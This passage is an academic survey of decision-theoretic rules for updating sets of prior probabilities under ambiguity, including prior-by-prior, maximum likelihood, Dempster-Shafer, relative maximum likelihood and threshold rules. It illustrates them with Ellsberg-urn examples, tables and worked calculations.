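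A fair coin and Ellsberg's urn are enough to produce dilation. Someone tosses the coin, draws a ball, and announces only whether the two match, where heads matches black and tails matches the other colours. The probability of a match is 1/2 under every prior. Given a match, the probability of heads is b, the prior probability of drawing black, which runs from 0 to 2/3. Given no match, it is 1 − b, which runs from 1/3 to 1. The agent starts with a probability of exactly 1/2 for heads and ends with a range of probabilities, whichever announcement it hears.

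The loss affects choices too. Before the announcement, a bet on heads is worth 1/2 to the agent. Afterwards its best bet is tails if there is a match and heads if there is none, but either bet is worth only 1/3. The agent would therefore rather bet at once than wait for free information. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, point out that this conflicts with Ramsey and Good's result that a Bayesian with one prior always has reason to acquire free information before a final decision. Siniscalchi's reply to Al-Najjar and Weinstein also applies here, since an agent that could commit to betting on heads would lose nothing by listening to the announcement.

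*Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) cites dilation as one motive for studying other update rules. It also proves that conditioning cannot produce the opposite, a narrower range of probabilities for an event after every outcome, when an experiment has finitely many outcomes. Under each prior, the original probability is an average of the conditional ones, so the prior that gave the event its highest probability must give it at least as high a probability after some outcome.

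It is less clear that dilation is a mistake. Once the agent hears that the coin and the ball match, "heads" and "black" are the same event. The announcement was equally likely whatever the urn held, so it gives no information about the number of black balls. An agent who still gave heads a probability of exactly 1/2 would have to give black the same probability, and so would form a precise opinion about the urn from an uninformative announcement. On this view, the agent's ignorance about black extends to heads because the two events now coincide. Dropping the priors that made the announcement unlikely would not prevent dilation, since every prior gave it the same probability.

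### Should unlikely priors count?

It is harder to answer the complaint that prior-by-prior updating never discards a prior that gave the event positive probability. In Ellsberg's urn, the agent values a bet on black at 0 after "not yellow" only because the urn might have held 60 yellow balls. With 60 yellow balls, the announcement was only a third as likely as with none.

Kovach (2015), in *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating*, puts the objection in terms of a saver who consults three experts about whether the economy will grow, stay constant or shrink. The saver learns that it will not grow. The experts had given this probabilities of 5/12, 5/6 and 11/12. A saver who updates every prior goes on treating the worst forecaster as the equal of the best, and so draws no inference about whom to believe. (In Kovach's numbers the worst forecaster happens to agree with the middle one after updating,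 since both then give "constant" a probability of 4/5. The saver would have to ignore both of them for the change to matter.)

Repeated observations make the problem worse. Suppose the agent's priors cover every composition of Ellsberg's urn, and it watches a hundred draws, with the ball put back each time. Every ball is black. The draws rule out an urn with no black balls but not an urn with one, even though that urn would produce this record with probability (1/90)^100. A bet on black for the next draw is therefore worth 1/90, the same as after the first black ball. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) shows that, under the generalized Bayes rule, an agent that starts without prior information cannot learn however strong the data are. Hill's *Updating Confidence in Beliefs* (2019) proposes a new rule partly because existing rules for sets of priors have trouble with an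 agent that starts from complete ignorance.

Pires concedes that one can call the rule extreme, but defends it by arguing that a maxmin agent is likely to be conservative and would not reject a distribution unless it was sure that the distribution could not be the true one. This argument works reasonably well for a single announcement about one ball. It is much less persuasive after a hundred black balls, because an agent that requires certainty would still keep hypotheses that no statistician would.

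A critic of updating every prior still has to explain what is wrong with the axiom. Suppose that after "not yellow" the agent keeps only the prior that made this announcement most likely, as maximum likelihood updating requires. It then gives black probability 2/3 and prefers a bet on black to a known 1/2 chance of the $100 prize. Before the announcement, the agent compares the known chance with an act that pays $100 on black, nothing on red and the same 1/2 chance on yellow. The act has expected utility 1/3 + b/2, which could be as low as 1/3, so the agent prefers the known chance. It would turn down in advance an exchange that it expects to make if it hears "not yellow".

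Kovach finds this acceptable. He argues that before any news arrives, the agent may lack the confidence to commit itself, and the news can help it decide which priors to trust. He keeps the other half of the axiom, under which an agent that prefers fEy to y ex ante must not prefer y to f after E. But he also sees an advantage in keeping every prior, because the agent then ends up with the same beliefs whatever order the information arrives in. An agent that discards priors as it learns can give too much weight to early news.

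### The axiom beyond maxmin

Li (2022), in *Updating uncertainty-averse preferences*, offers a different answer to the complaint about unlikely priors. Li applies Pires's axiom to a wider class of preferences, which keep uncertainty aversion but relax certainty independence. One family in this class, variational preferences, attaches a cost c(p) of zero or more to every distribution p, and values an act at

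V(f) = min over p of [EU(f, p) + c(p)].

The agent takes a distribution with a high cost less seriously, because such a distribution determines the value of an act only if the act does very badly under it. Maxmin is the special case in which the members of P have zero cost and all other distributions have infinite cost. After E, the axiom sets the cost of a distribution q on E to the lowest value of c(p)/p(E) among the priors p that Bayes' rule turns into q.

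Dividing a prior's cost by p(E) raises it by a larger factor if the prior made the event less likely. Suppose two compositions of Ellsberg's urn, one with 10 black balls and one with 50, have the same positive cost before the announcement. "Not yellow" has probability 4/9 under the first and 8/9 under the second, so after the announcement the first has twice the cost of the second. Under maxmin the division changes nothing, because every cost is either zero or infinite.

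Confidence preferences are another family. With utilities starting from zero, the agent divides the expected utility under each prior by its confidence in that prior, a number between 0 and 1, and again takes the minimum. After the event E, the axiom requires the agent to divide each prior's shortfall from full confidence (1 minus the confidence) by p(E), the probability that prior gave E. A prior whose shortfall is at least p(E) drops out. For example, an agent with confidence 0.9 in a prior that gave E probability 0.05 would stop using that prior, because the shortfall of 0.1 exceeds 0.05.

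Li concludes that the problem may be the maxmin formula rather than the rule. This is only a partial answer, because a prior with zero cost or full confidence keeps that status however unlikely it made the event. Someone who starts with full confidence in every composition of the urn would therefore be no better off.

The axiom does not transfer automatically to the whole class, because the fixed-point equation may have several solutions, which would give the agent several conditional values for one act. Li shows that the solution is unique if improving an act's outcome in any state makes the act better and the value function is concave, meaning that it assigns a mixture of two acts at least the corresponding average of their values. The value of fEy minus the value of y is then a concave function of y's utility, and it can fall to zero and become negative only once. Variational and confidence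 preferences always meet the concavity condition. The smooth model of Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, in which the agent averages over priors with a function that penalises low expected utilities, meets it only for some such functions. Even when the solution is unique, the conditional value generally has no explicit formula, and one has to solve the equation for each act.

Other extensions drop uncertainty aversion instead. *Updating Choquet Beliefs* (Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey) applies the axiom to Choquet expected utility and shows that, together with consequentialism, it leads to a counterpart of full Bayesian updating for the agent's non-additive "probability". *Reexamination on updating Choquet beliefs* (Horie, 2013) gives a counterexample in which the updated preference violates the axiom, and shows that a weaker axiom restores the result.

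The theorem of Chandrasekher and colleagues suggests what goes wrong. It covers all invariant biseparable preferences, including Choquet expected utility, and assumes little more about the conditional preference than that it is complete, transitive and continuous. C-dynamic consistency then holds exactly when the agent updates every prior in every set from which Optimism can choose. The resulting preference is always invariant biseparable, but it is not guaranteed to keep the Choquet form. No other conditional preference satisfies the axiom. Several collections of sets may represent the same ex ante ranking, but updating any of them gives the same ranking after E. If an alpha-maxmin agent instead updates P and keeps alpha fixed, the ranking after E can depend on which P and alpha are used to represent the ex ante ranking.

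## Which axiom makes the agent keep only the priors that gave the event the highest probability?

Maximum likelihood updating applies Bayes' rule only to the priors that gave the event its highest probability. The axiom behind it is like Pires's, except that the payoff outside the event is very good rather than as good as the act. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1993), in *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, connected the axiom to this rule for one part of the maxmin class, and Cheng extended the result to the whole class more than 25 years later.

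### Fixing what the agent would otherwise have received

Without the sure-thing principle, the ranking that Savage's method gives after E depends on the act h used outside E. Gilboa and Schmeidler accept this dependence and fix one h for all comparisons. The agent then ranks f above g after E exactly when it ranks fEh above gEh ex ante.

Any rule of this kind satisfies consequentialism, because h replaces the outcomes of f and g outside E. It is also commutative, which means that the order of learning makes no difference. Suppose the agent learns A and then B. To compare two acts after B, it replaces their outcomes outside B with those of h, then ranks the resulting acts as it would have after learning A. That ranking requires replacing their outcomes outside A with those of h as well. Both acts then have the same outcomes as h except in the states that belong to both A and B. The agent would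 have made the same comparison if it had learned B first, or both facts at once.

Most choices of h, however, do not preserve the form of the preference. Suppose the maxmin agent facing Ellsberg's urn learns "not yellow", and h gives a 1/2 chance of the $100 prize on yellow. A bet on red is then as good as a sure 1/3 chance of the prize. By certainty independence, an even mixture of this bet and the prize should be as good as a 2/3 chance. The mixture wins for certain on red and with chance 1/2 on black. With h on yellow, it gives the same chance on black and yellow, so its ex ante value is 2/3 whatever b is. A certain prize on red and black, with h on yellow, is also worth 2/3 in the worst case, where the urn holds no black balls. The agent therefore finds the mixture as good as the prize. This violates certainty independence, so the updated preference is neither maxmin nor Choquet.

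### Capacities and the two extreme payoffs

Choquet expected utility replaces the probability distribution with a capacity. A capacity v, the agent's non-additive "probability", assigns each event a number from 0 to 1, gives the certain event 1, and never gives an event less than it gives any part of that event. If an act pays x on the event A and something worse, y, everywhere else, the agent values it at

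v(A) × u(x) + [1 − v(A)] × u(y).

For an act with more than two outcomes, the agent goes through the outcomes from best to worst and weights each by how much its states add to the capacity.

These agents are also maxmin agents when their capacity is convex, meaning that v(A or B) + v(A and B) is at least v(A) + v(B) for all events A and B. The core of a convex capacity is the set of distributions that give every event at least its capacity, and an act's Choquet value is its lowest expected utility over the core. For example, if the capacity of each event in Ellsberg's urn is its lowest probability, red has capacity 1/3, black and yellow have 0 each, and black-or-yellow has 2/3. This capacity is convex, and its core is the set P of all possible compositions.

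Gilboa and Schmeidler proved, as summarised in Horie's (2007) *A General Update Rule for Convex Capacities*, that a fixed-act rule keeps the updated preference in the Choquet class only if h pays the best prize on some event and the worst prize in all other states. A Choquet agent's weights depend on how an act orders the states, and the agent satisfies independence among acts that order them in the same way. The best or worst prize stays at the top or bottom of the ranking whatever the agent receives inside E. An intermediate payoff, like the 1/2 chance above, ranks above some payoffs and below others, so mixing can change its rank and therefore the weights.

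The two simplest choices put the best prize in every state outside E, or the worst prize in every such state. Pires explains why Gilboa and Schmeidler call the first choice pessimistic: the agent imagines that it would have received the best possible outcome if E had not happened, so news of E is a disappointment. With the worst prize outside E, the news is a relief, and economists call the rule optimistic. For an event A inside E, the two rules give the new capacities

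pessimistic: v(A given E) = [v(A or not-E) − v(not-E)] / [1 − v(not-E)]

optimistic: v(A given E) = v(A) / v(E).

The pessimistic formula is the Dempster-Shafer rule, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in statistics in the 1960s and 1970s. It follows from the choice of h. With utility 1 for the best prize and 0 for the worst, a bet on A that also pays the best prize if E does not happen is worth v(A or not-E). A bet that pays the best prize with known probability x if E happens, and for certain if it does not, is worth v(not-E) + [1 − v(not-E)] × x. Setting the two equal and solving for x gives the formula.

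After "not yellow", a bet on either colour has the following values under these rules and under Pires's axiom.

| What a yellow ball is assumed to pay | Bet on red | Bet on black |
|---|---|---|
| Best prize (pessimistic rule) | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Worst prize (optimistic rule) | 1 | 0 |
| Something exactly as good as the bet (Pires's axiom) | 1/3 | 0 |

The agent bets on black under the pessimistic rule and on red under the optimistic one. Each bet matches one of the two common choices in Ellsberg's experiment.

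"Optimistic" and "pessimistic" describe how the agent regards the news and are a poor guide to how it values its bets afterwards. Horie (2016), in *Bayesian Updating for Complementarily Additive Beliefs under Ambiguity*, gives an example with a die, where an event containing k of the six numbers has capacity k²/36. The agent learns that the number is 1, 2 or 3 and considers a bet that pays $90 on 1. If utility equals money, the bet is worth about $23.33 under the pessimistic rule, $10 under the optimistic rule, and about $4.29 under the rule that corresponds to Pires's axiom. An agent choosing between the bet and $10 for certain would therefore take the bet under the pessimistic rule, be indifferent under the optimistic rule, and take the $10 under the rule that corresponds to Pires's axiom.

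Horie also shows why these three rules recur. The result lets the payoff outside E depend on how good the act is after E, which a fixed h does not allow. For two-outcome acts and a class of preferences that includes maxmin and Choquet, the only possible updates then come from these three rules, or from applying different ones in turn to different states outside E.

### When the pessimistic rule is maximum likelihood

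Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that the Dempster-Shafer rule and maximum likelihood updating coincide for agents whose preferences are both Choquet and maxmin. They present this as a foundation for classical statistics, where maximum likelihood is a standard estimation method.

The theorem applies to Ellsberg's urn. When the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, maximum likelihood updating keeps only the prior with b = 2/3, under which the urn holds no yellow balls. Red and black then have the values in the first row of the table, so the agent bets on black, whereas it bets on red under prior-by-prior updating.

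The general argument uses nested events. Suppose an act pays the best prize outside E. The states where it pays at least a given amount form an event, and these events grow as the amount falls. The smallest contains every state outside E. A prior that gives all these events their lowest probability at once minimizes the act's expected utility, and the core of a convex capacity contains such a prior. This prior gives not-E its lowest probability and therefore E its highest, so a maxmin agent's worst-case priors for the act always include a maximum likelihood prior.

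*Extended Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Choquet Beliefs* (Cheng 2021) uses a theorem that Lloyd Shapley proved in 1971 to turn this property into a test. A closed, convex set of priors is the core of a convex capacity if and only if, for every nested sequence of events, a single prior in the set gives every event in the sequence its highest probability.

Many sets of priors fail the test. Suppose there are three states and P is the line segment from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.1, 0.6, 0.3). The second endpoint gives state 2 its highest probability, 0.6, but the first gives the event E = {1, 2} its highest probability, 0.8, so no prior in P maximizes both probabilities. Let the best prize have utility 0, and let f have utility −1 in state 2 and 0 elsewhere. After E, the three rules value f as follows.

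- The pessimistic rule first values f with the best prize in state 3. The lowest expected utility is −0.6, from the second endpoint. A constant act with utility x below 0, also with the best prize in state 3, has lowest expected utility 0.8x, from the first endpoint. The two are equal at x = −0.75.
- Maximum likelihood updating keeps only the first endpoint, which gives f the value −0.3/0.8 = −0.375.
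- Prior-by-prior updating uses the second endpoint, the worst for f after conditioning, and gives it −0.6/0.7, or about −0.857.

The pessimistic value combines a numerator from one prior with a denominator from another, and the resulting preference is not maxmin. Certainty independence requires an even mixture of f with a constant act of utility −1 to be worth −0.875. But with the best prize in state 3, the mixture's lowest expected utility is −0.65, and dividing by 0.8 gives −0.8125. An agent outside the Choquet class who follows the pessimistic rule can therefore start with a maxmin preference and end up with a preference that no set of priors can represent.

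Maximum likelihood updating always yields a maxmin preference, but outside the shared class it can lack commutativity, the other advantage of fixed-act rules. Suppose someone draws a ball from one of two urns, each holding ten balls, and the agent's priors are all the mixtures of the two urns' distributions.

| | Red | Black | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First urn | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Second urn | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

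If the agent hears "not green" first, it keeps only the first urn, and after "not yellow" it gives red a probability of 2/3. If it hears "not yellow" first, it keeps only the second urn and ends with 1/3. If it hears both at once, the news has the same probability under both urns, so it keeps every prior, and the probability of red ranges from 1/3 to 2/3.

### The axiom for every maxmin preference

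In the three-state example, the pessimistic rule fails because the best prize is not good enough. If the payoff in state 3 had utility z, the expected utility of f with that payoff would be −0.3 + 0.2z at the first endpoint and −0.6 + 0.3z at the second. From z = 3 upwards, the first endpoint is the worst case, because it gives the very good payoff the lowest probability. The equation for the conditional value then becomes

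0.8x + 0.2z = −0.3 + 0.2z,

and its solution is −0.375, the maximum likelihood value.

The required payoff depends on the act. If f had utility −2 in state 2, z would have to be at least 6. Cheng finds the same pattern in another example, where a bet that pays 1 in one state needs a payoff of 2 outside the event, and a bet that pays 2 in that state needs 4. No single prize works for every act, so a fixed h cannot characterise maximum likelihood updating for the whole maxmin class.

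Cheng's axiom therefore lets the payoff outside E vary with f and E. If the agent is indifferent between f and a constant act x after E, it must be indifferent between fEz and xEz ex ante, where z is a payoff that is sufficiently good for f and E. Cheng proves that maxmin conditional preferences satisfy this axiom exactly when they come from maximum likelihood updating. The theorem assumes that the agent keeps the same utility function and obeys consequentialism, and it applies to events that every prior gives positive probability.

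To see why the axiom works, let M be the highest probability that any prior gives E. If z is good enough, the agent judges both acts by priors that give E probability M, and their values are

V(xEz) = M × u(x) + (1 − M) × u(z)

V(fEz) = M × [min of EU(f, p given E) over priors p with p(E) = M] + (1 − M) × u(z).

M and the terms in u(z) cancel, so u(x), the conditional value of f, equals the lowest expected utility of f among the updated maximum likelihood priors.

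Priors cannot appear in an axiom about choices, so Cheng has to define "sufficiently good" by what the agent chooses ex ante. A test act gives one lottery inside E and a better one outside it, so a maxmin agent always evaluates it by the priors that make E most probable. If the agent also evaluates fEz by one of these priors, mixing the test act into fEz and xEz in the same proportion cannot create or break an indifference between them. The payoff z is sufficiently good if no test act, mixed in any proportion, creates or breaks such an indifference, and if the same is true for every better payoff.

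The simple form of the axiom requires utility to have no upper limit, since otherwise a good enough payoff may not exist. It also requires P to have finitely many corners. If P has a rounded edge, the worst prior may keep moving closer to the maximum likelihood priors as z improves, without reaching them. Cheng gives a more complicated version that requires neither assumption.

The axiom is harder to defend as a principle of rationality than Pires's. She chooses the payoff outside E so that the probability of E doesn't affect the comparison, whereas Cheng's very good payoff makes that probability decisive. One could just as well put a terrible payoff outside E. The agent would then judge both acts by the priors that gave E the lowest probability, and would keep only those. The optimistic rule does this in Ellsberg's urn when it gives red a value of 1. Disappointment and relief are equally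 understandable reactions to news, so the case for the very good payoff has to rest on the statistical idea that evidence favours the hypotheses that made it most probable.

### Can one observation justify discarding almost every prior?

That idea supports dropping some priors, but maximum likelihood updating drops every prior that falls even slightly short of the highest likelihood. An urn with 30 red balls, 59 black and one yellow gives "not yellow" a probability of 89/90, yet the agent rules out this composition just as it rules out the one with 60 yellow balls, which gives a probability of 1/3. It keeps only the composition with no yellow balls, so after news about one ball it acts as if it knew the colors of all 90.

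The cut-off also makes the result sensitive to tiny changes in P. In the three-state example, the endpoints give E probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, so the agent keeps only the first. If both gave E a probability of 0.8, the agent would keep the whole segment, but if the second gave it 0.799, the agent would again keep only the first. A difference in P too small for any experiment to detect can therefore determine whether the agent faces any ambiguity after E.

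The rule works less well when the agent updates repeatedly. Suppose the agent watches draws from Ellsberg's urn, with the ball put back each time, and the first ball is black. It keeps only b = 2/3 and gives black a probability of 2/3 on the next draw. This avoids the paralysis of prior-by-prior updating. But if the second ball is yellow, Bayes' rule is undefined, because the one remaining prior gave yellow probability 0. An agent that saw both balls before updating would have concluded that the urn holds 30 balls of each colour. A statistician avoids the problem by going back to the full set of hypotheses and re-estimating from all the data. An agent can do the same only if it remembers the priors it has discarded, so its preference after the first draw does not determine its preference after the second.

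A defender of maximum likelihood can reply that an observation may carry information about both which state has occurred and which probability law governs the states. Wang distinguishes these two kinds of learning and argues that they need not follow the same rule. From "not yellow", the agent learns something about both the ball and the urn. Prior-by-prior updating uses only the information about the ball, which counts against it. But the distinction does not favour maximum likelihood over a milder rule that also uses the information about the urn.

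How much the objection matters depends on the shape of P. Suppose the agent trusts one distribution but not completely, so that P contains every mixture that gives this distribution weight 0.8 and any distribution weight 0.2. For any act, the worst prior after E puts the remaining 0.2 on the act's worst state inside E. This also makes E as probable as possible, so maximum likelihood updating keeps that prior. The two rules therefore agree about every act, even though maximum likelihood updating discards most of P.

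The two rules also give different results in a similar example where the agent has mixed attitudes. Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey (2009), in *Comparing Three Ways to Update Choquet Beliefs*, consider an agent who puts most of its weight on expected utility under one prior and divides the rest between an act's best and worst outcomes. Suppose the rest is 0.2, the agent divides it evenly, and the prior gives E probability 1/2. Under the generalized Bayes rule for capacities, the weight on the two extreme outcomes rises to 1/3 and is still divided evenly. Under the Dempster-Shafer rule, this weight stays at 0.2 but all of it goes to the worst outcome, and under the optimistic rule all of it goes to the best. Any news therefore makes a partly optimistic agent purely pessimistic under the Dempster-Shafer rule and purely optimistic under the optimistic rule. Eichberger and colleagues count this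 strongly against both of these fixed-act rules, since they expect information to change beliefs but not attitudes. The objection does not apply to a maxmin agent, because it has no optimism to begin with.

Maximum likelihood updating does not guarantee that the agent sticks to earlier plans either. *The ex-Ante non-optimality of the Dempster-Schafer updating rule for ambiguous beliefs* shows that an agent who follows the Dempster-Shafer rule does not always make the choices that look best beforehand. In the urn, this happens when a yellow ball pays nothing, because the agent plans to bet on red but bets on black after "not yellow". Prior-by-prior updating has the same problem when a yellow ball pays the prize, so neither rule does better on this point.

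Kovach's example of a saver with three experts makes a clearer case for an alternative to maximum likelihood updating. A saver who uses this rule to exclude the worst expert must also ignore the middle one, whose forecast was almost as good as the best.

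## Which axioms allow some priors to be dropped and others kept?

A rule between prior-by-prior updating and maximum likelihood updating needs an additional parameter, a threshold for how unlikely the event must be under a prior before the agent drops that prior. Cheng and Kovach each weaken the axioms behind the two extremes so that they leave one such threshold unspecified.

Let M be the highest probability that any prior in P gives E, and let P* be the set of priors in P that give E this probability. After E, the agent applies Bayes' rule to the following priors.

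- Cheng's relative maximum likelihood rule: every average k × p + (1 − k) × q, with p in P* and q in P. This shrinks P towards its likeliest members.
- Kovach's partial Bayesian rule: every p in P for which p(E) is at least t × M.

Both k and t lie between 0 and 1. At 0 the agent updates every prior, and at 1 it updates only the maximum likelihood priors. In the saver example, a value of t between 5/11 and 10/11 excludes the worst expert but keeps the middle one.

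In Ellsberg's urn, after "not yellow", the rules give these results.

| | Values of b kept | Updated probability of red | Value of red | Value of black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng | 2k/3 to 2/3 | 1/3 to 1/(1 + 2k) | 1/3 | 2k/(1 + 2k) |
| Kovach, t at least 1/3 | t − 1/3 to 2/3 | 1/3 to 1/(3t) | 1/3 | 1 − 1/(3t) |

The agent bets on red if k is below 1/4 and on black if k is above 1/4. Under the threshold rule, the agent switches from red to black at t = 1/2. The two rules keep the same priors whenever t = (1 + 2k)/3, because P is a line segment and both rules drop priors from the end where the announcement is least likely.

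### Where shrinking and testing differ

The rules give different results when P has more than one dimension. Kovach uses an urn with red, blue and yellow balls, where P contains every weighted average of three distributions.

| | Red | Blue | Yellow | Probability of "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prior | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Second prior | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Third prior | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

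Suppose t = 13/18, so a prior needs a likelihood of 0.65 to pass. After "not yellow", the probability of red ranges from about 0.42 to 0.75. Shrinking P halfway towards the first prior instead gives the same lower end but an upper end of about 0.62. The shrunken set excludes the second prior, which assigns the announcement probability 0.80, but includes the even average of the first and third, which assigns it only 0.65.

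Cheng presents this as an advantage, since the rule takes account of the shape of P as well as likelihood. It is hard to see why an agent that doubts priors because they predicted badly should want this. Like maximum likelihood updating, shrinking is also sensitive to tiny changes in P. An agent with k = 1/2 keeps a whole segment of priors if both ends give E the same probability, but only half of it if one end gives E a slightly lower probability. A threshold below 1 avoids this jump, because all priors that give E nearly the highest probability pass.

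The example also shows that an intermediate rule can produce a preference that neither extreme produces. After "not yellow", bets on red and blue are worth 1/4 each if the agent updates every prior and 1/2 each if it keeps only the first, so it is indifferent between the bets under both rules. With t = 1/2, the bet on red is worth 0.3 and the bet on blue 0.25, so the agent strictly prefers red.

### The weakened axioms

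Cheng relaxes Pires's axiom and the maximum likelihood axiom from indifferences to inequalities. If the agent is indifferent between an act f and a constant act x after E, then before E, fEx must be no better than x, and fEz must be no worse than xEz for a sufficiently good payoff z. The updated set must therefore lie between the sets given by the two original axioms.

A further axiom selects one set in that region. It requires f to be as good as g after E if fEx is as good as gEx and fEz is as good as gEz, where z is sufficiently good for both acts. The agent may then distinguish between two acts after E only if she distinguishes between them in at least one of these two extreme comparisons. Together, the axioms hold exactly when the agent shrinks P by some k.

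The urn shows how this works. Suppose the agent values a bet on black at 1/3 after "not yellow". Beforehand, a bet on black that also pays a 1/3 chance of the prize on yellow is worth 2/9, which is 1/9 less than a sure 1/3 chance. If yellow pays the whole prize instead, the bet is worth 2/3. A 1/3 chance on red and black, with the prize on yellow, is worth only 1/3, so the bet now exceeds its benchmark by 1/3. The degree of contraction is the shortfall divided by the sum of the shortfall and the excess:

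k = (1/9) / (1/9 + 1/3) = 1/4.

The further axiom makes this ratio the same for every act with a shortfall or an excess, so one such act is enough to measure k.

Kovach keeps the half of Pires's axiom that prevents the agent from adding new distributions, and then needs a way to determine which priors survive without mentioning priors in the axiom. His solution amounts to offering the agent a swap in which the bets stay the same but the ball comes from an urn of known composition. A maxmin agent accepts this swap for every bet exactly when the known composition belongs to P, because only then is each bet's expected utility under that composition at least as high as its worst case over P.

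After the news "not yellow", someone removes the yellow balls from the known urn and repeats the offer. Kovach's axiom applies to two known urns that the agent would have accepted before the news. If the agent still accepts the urn under which the news was less likely, it must still accept the other. For example, an agent that would still swap to an urn that started with 30 red, 15 black and 45 yellow balls must also swap to one that started with 30 of each. Shrinking violates this axiom in the example with three priors, and Cheng notes that the threshold rule violates the axiom that fixes k.

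### Can an observer find the parameter, and may it change?

An observer who sees the agent's choices before and after E can determine k whenever two priors disagree about the probability of E, but can't always determine the threshold t. In Ellsberg's urn, every composition gives "not yellow" at least a third of the highest probability that any composition gives it, so agents with t = 0.1 and t = 0.3 make identical choices. Kovach shows that t is unique only if the choices after E violate Pires's axiom and so reveal that the agent has dropped some priors. Otherwise he sets t to zero by convention.

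None of these axioms compares one event with another, so the parameter may vary with the event. Kovach gives a reason for allowing this, which is that an agent may draw weaker conclusions from a source it considers unreliable. Cheng also points to an experiment with signals of unknown accuracy, in which some choices imply a k below 1/2 after good news and above 1/2 after bad news. However, someone who has observed the agent after one event can't predict the parameter's value after another.

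Both authors therefore add stronger axioms that force a single value. Kovach requires the swaps to be consistent across events once each urn's likelihood is divided by the highest likelihood for that event. This gives the constant-threshold version that Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider had already used to study learning and asset prices. Cheng matches acts across two events in the same two extreme comparisons, and leaves open whether a weaker restriction would be enough, such as requiring that when two events have the same k, their union has it too.

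The order of news can matter even when the parameter is constant. In the earlier example of two urns, "not green" favoured the first and "not yellow" the second. With a threshold of up to 7/9, the agent keeps both urns throughout, so order has no effect. With k = 1/2, it ends up giving red a probability of at least 1/2 if it hears "not green" first, and at most 1/2 if it hears "not yellow" first. Kovach proves that only a threshold of zero guarantees that order won't matter for any set of priors. Epstein and Schneider avoid the problem by having the agent return to its original set each time and test it against all the data.

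The choice of k can overturn results in applied work. Cheng examines a published model in which a sender gains by using an ambiguous signal. The gain requires the receiver to keep considering a device that almost never produces the message just received. For any k above zero, the sender does worse with this scheme than with the best unambiguous signal. A different scheme, in which all devices send any given message equally often, still benefits the sender whatever k is, because the receiver cannot use likelihoods to rule out any device.

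### Confidence and stakes

Kovach shows that, among agents with the same ex ante preference, a higher threshold is equivalent to less ambiguity aversion after the event. Hill concludes from a similar result that the familiar rules fail to separate what an agent learns from how much confidence the agent demands before acting on it.

In his model the agent has a nested family of sets of priors, called a confidence ranking. A larger set supports fewer judgements, but the agent holds those judgements with more confidence. The agent evaluates each act by its lowest expected utility over one of the sets, and uses a larger set when more is at stake. After E, it goes through the family and keeps, from each set C,

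every p in C for which p(E) is at least r(C),

where the threshold r(C) is lower for larger sets. It then applies Bayes' rule to what remains. If no prior in C passes, the agent gives up the beliefs specific to that level and relies on those it holds with more confidence.

Even an agent that starts with the single set P can end up with a family of sets. In Ellsberg's urn, it could use a threshold above 1/2 for small bets and below 1/2 for large ones. After "not yellow" it would then bet on black for small stakes and on red for large ones. Hill knew of no experiment that had tested whether updating depends on stakes in this way. Scaling all the payoffs down doesn't change a maxmin ranking, but here it can switch the agent from red to black, so the later preference keeps the maxmin form only if the agent uses the same threshold at all stakes.

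The central axiom, Confidence Consistency, uses the half of Pires's axiom that Kovach keeps. Call a level of stakes resilient to E if, at that level, an agent that weakly prefers fEc to a constant act c before learning E always weakly prefers f to c afterwards. Hill requires that if one level is resilient, every higher level is too. An agent that keeps the conditional beliefs it relies on for small bets must therefore also keep those it relies on for large ones. Another axiom prevents the agent from replacing discarded beliefs with new ones. Together with consequentialism and the assumption that the agent is never indifferent among all acts after E, these axioms yield a general rule in which learning E may count against a prior for any reason. Two more axioms restrict that reason to the prior's having given E a low probability.

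An observer can find a unique highest threshold for each set in the family. The thresholds are unique for all sufficiently large sets, provided that the news changes some preference at every level of stakes. Hill also characterises agents that use the same thresholds for every event, but does not recommend doing so. His thresholds are absolute probabilities, and a long series of observations is improbable under every prior, so a fixed threshold of 0.01 would eventually eliminate every prior. The partial Bayesian rule avoids this by comparing each prior with the one that makes the observations most probable.

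### Complete ignorance and events of probability zero

Hill tests the rules on an investor who knows nothing about a new drug and so considers every cure probability from 0 to 1 possible. The drug then cures 75 of 100 patients. An investor who updates every prior learns nothing about the next patient, while one who uses maximum likelihood becomes certain that the chance of a cure is 0.75.

The intermediate rules give more sensible answers. If each prior puts probability 1 on a single cure rate, keeping the priors with at least a tenth of the highest likelihood leaves rates from about 0.65 to 0.83. Shrinking the set of all priors with k = 1/2 leaves the next patient's chance of being cured between about 0.73 and 0.77. Under Hill's rule, the range depends on what the investor is deciding, and for the largest investments she may still act as if she had learned nothing.

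Any t above zero also excludes priors that gave the event probability zero. Any k above zero averages such priors with one that gave the event its highest probability, so Bayes' rule applies to every member of the shrunken set. However, the theorems of Cheng and Kovach cover only events that every prior gives positive probability. If every prior in P gives the event probability zero, neither formula gives updated beliefs, and their axioms don't restrict what the agent does next.

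Hill's agent may have a wider set of priors to use when an event contradicts its current ones. Suppose it believes, with little confidence, that Ellsberg's urn holds no black balls, and at a higher confidence level it allows every composition. If someone draws a black ball, the agent abandons the first belief and updates the compositions that contain black balls. Very improbable events can have the same effect. An investor who relies on one precise market model, and then sees a crash that was almost impossible under the model, goes back to a wider set of models, whereas Bayes' rule would have kept the investor with the original one.

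### Signals of unknown reliability

All these rules can still produce dilation. Tang (2020), in *A Theory of Updating Ambiguous Information*, proposes a rule that excludes it, called conditional maximum likelihood or CML. Experimental evidence that ambiguity-averse people do not dilate was part of the motivation. The agent must start with one precise distribution over the states that matter for its payoffs, and may be uncertain only about how signals depend on those states. After a signal, the probability of each state s is proportional to

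max over p in P of p(s and the signal).

The agent thus finds, separately for each state, the prior most favourable to that state together with the signal.

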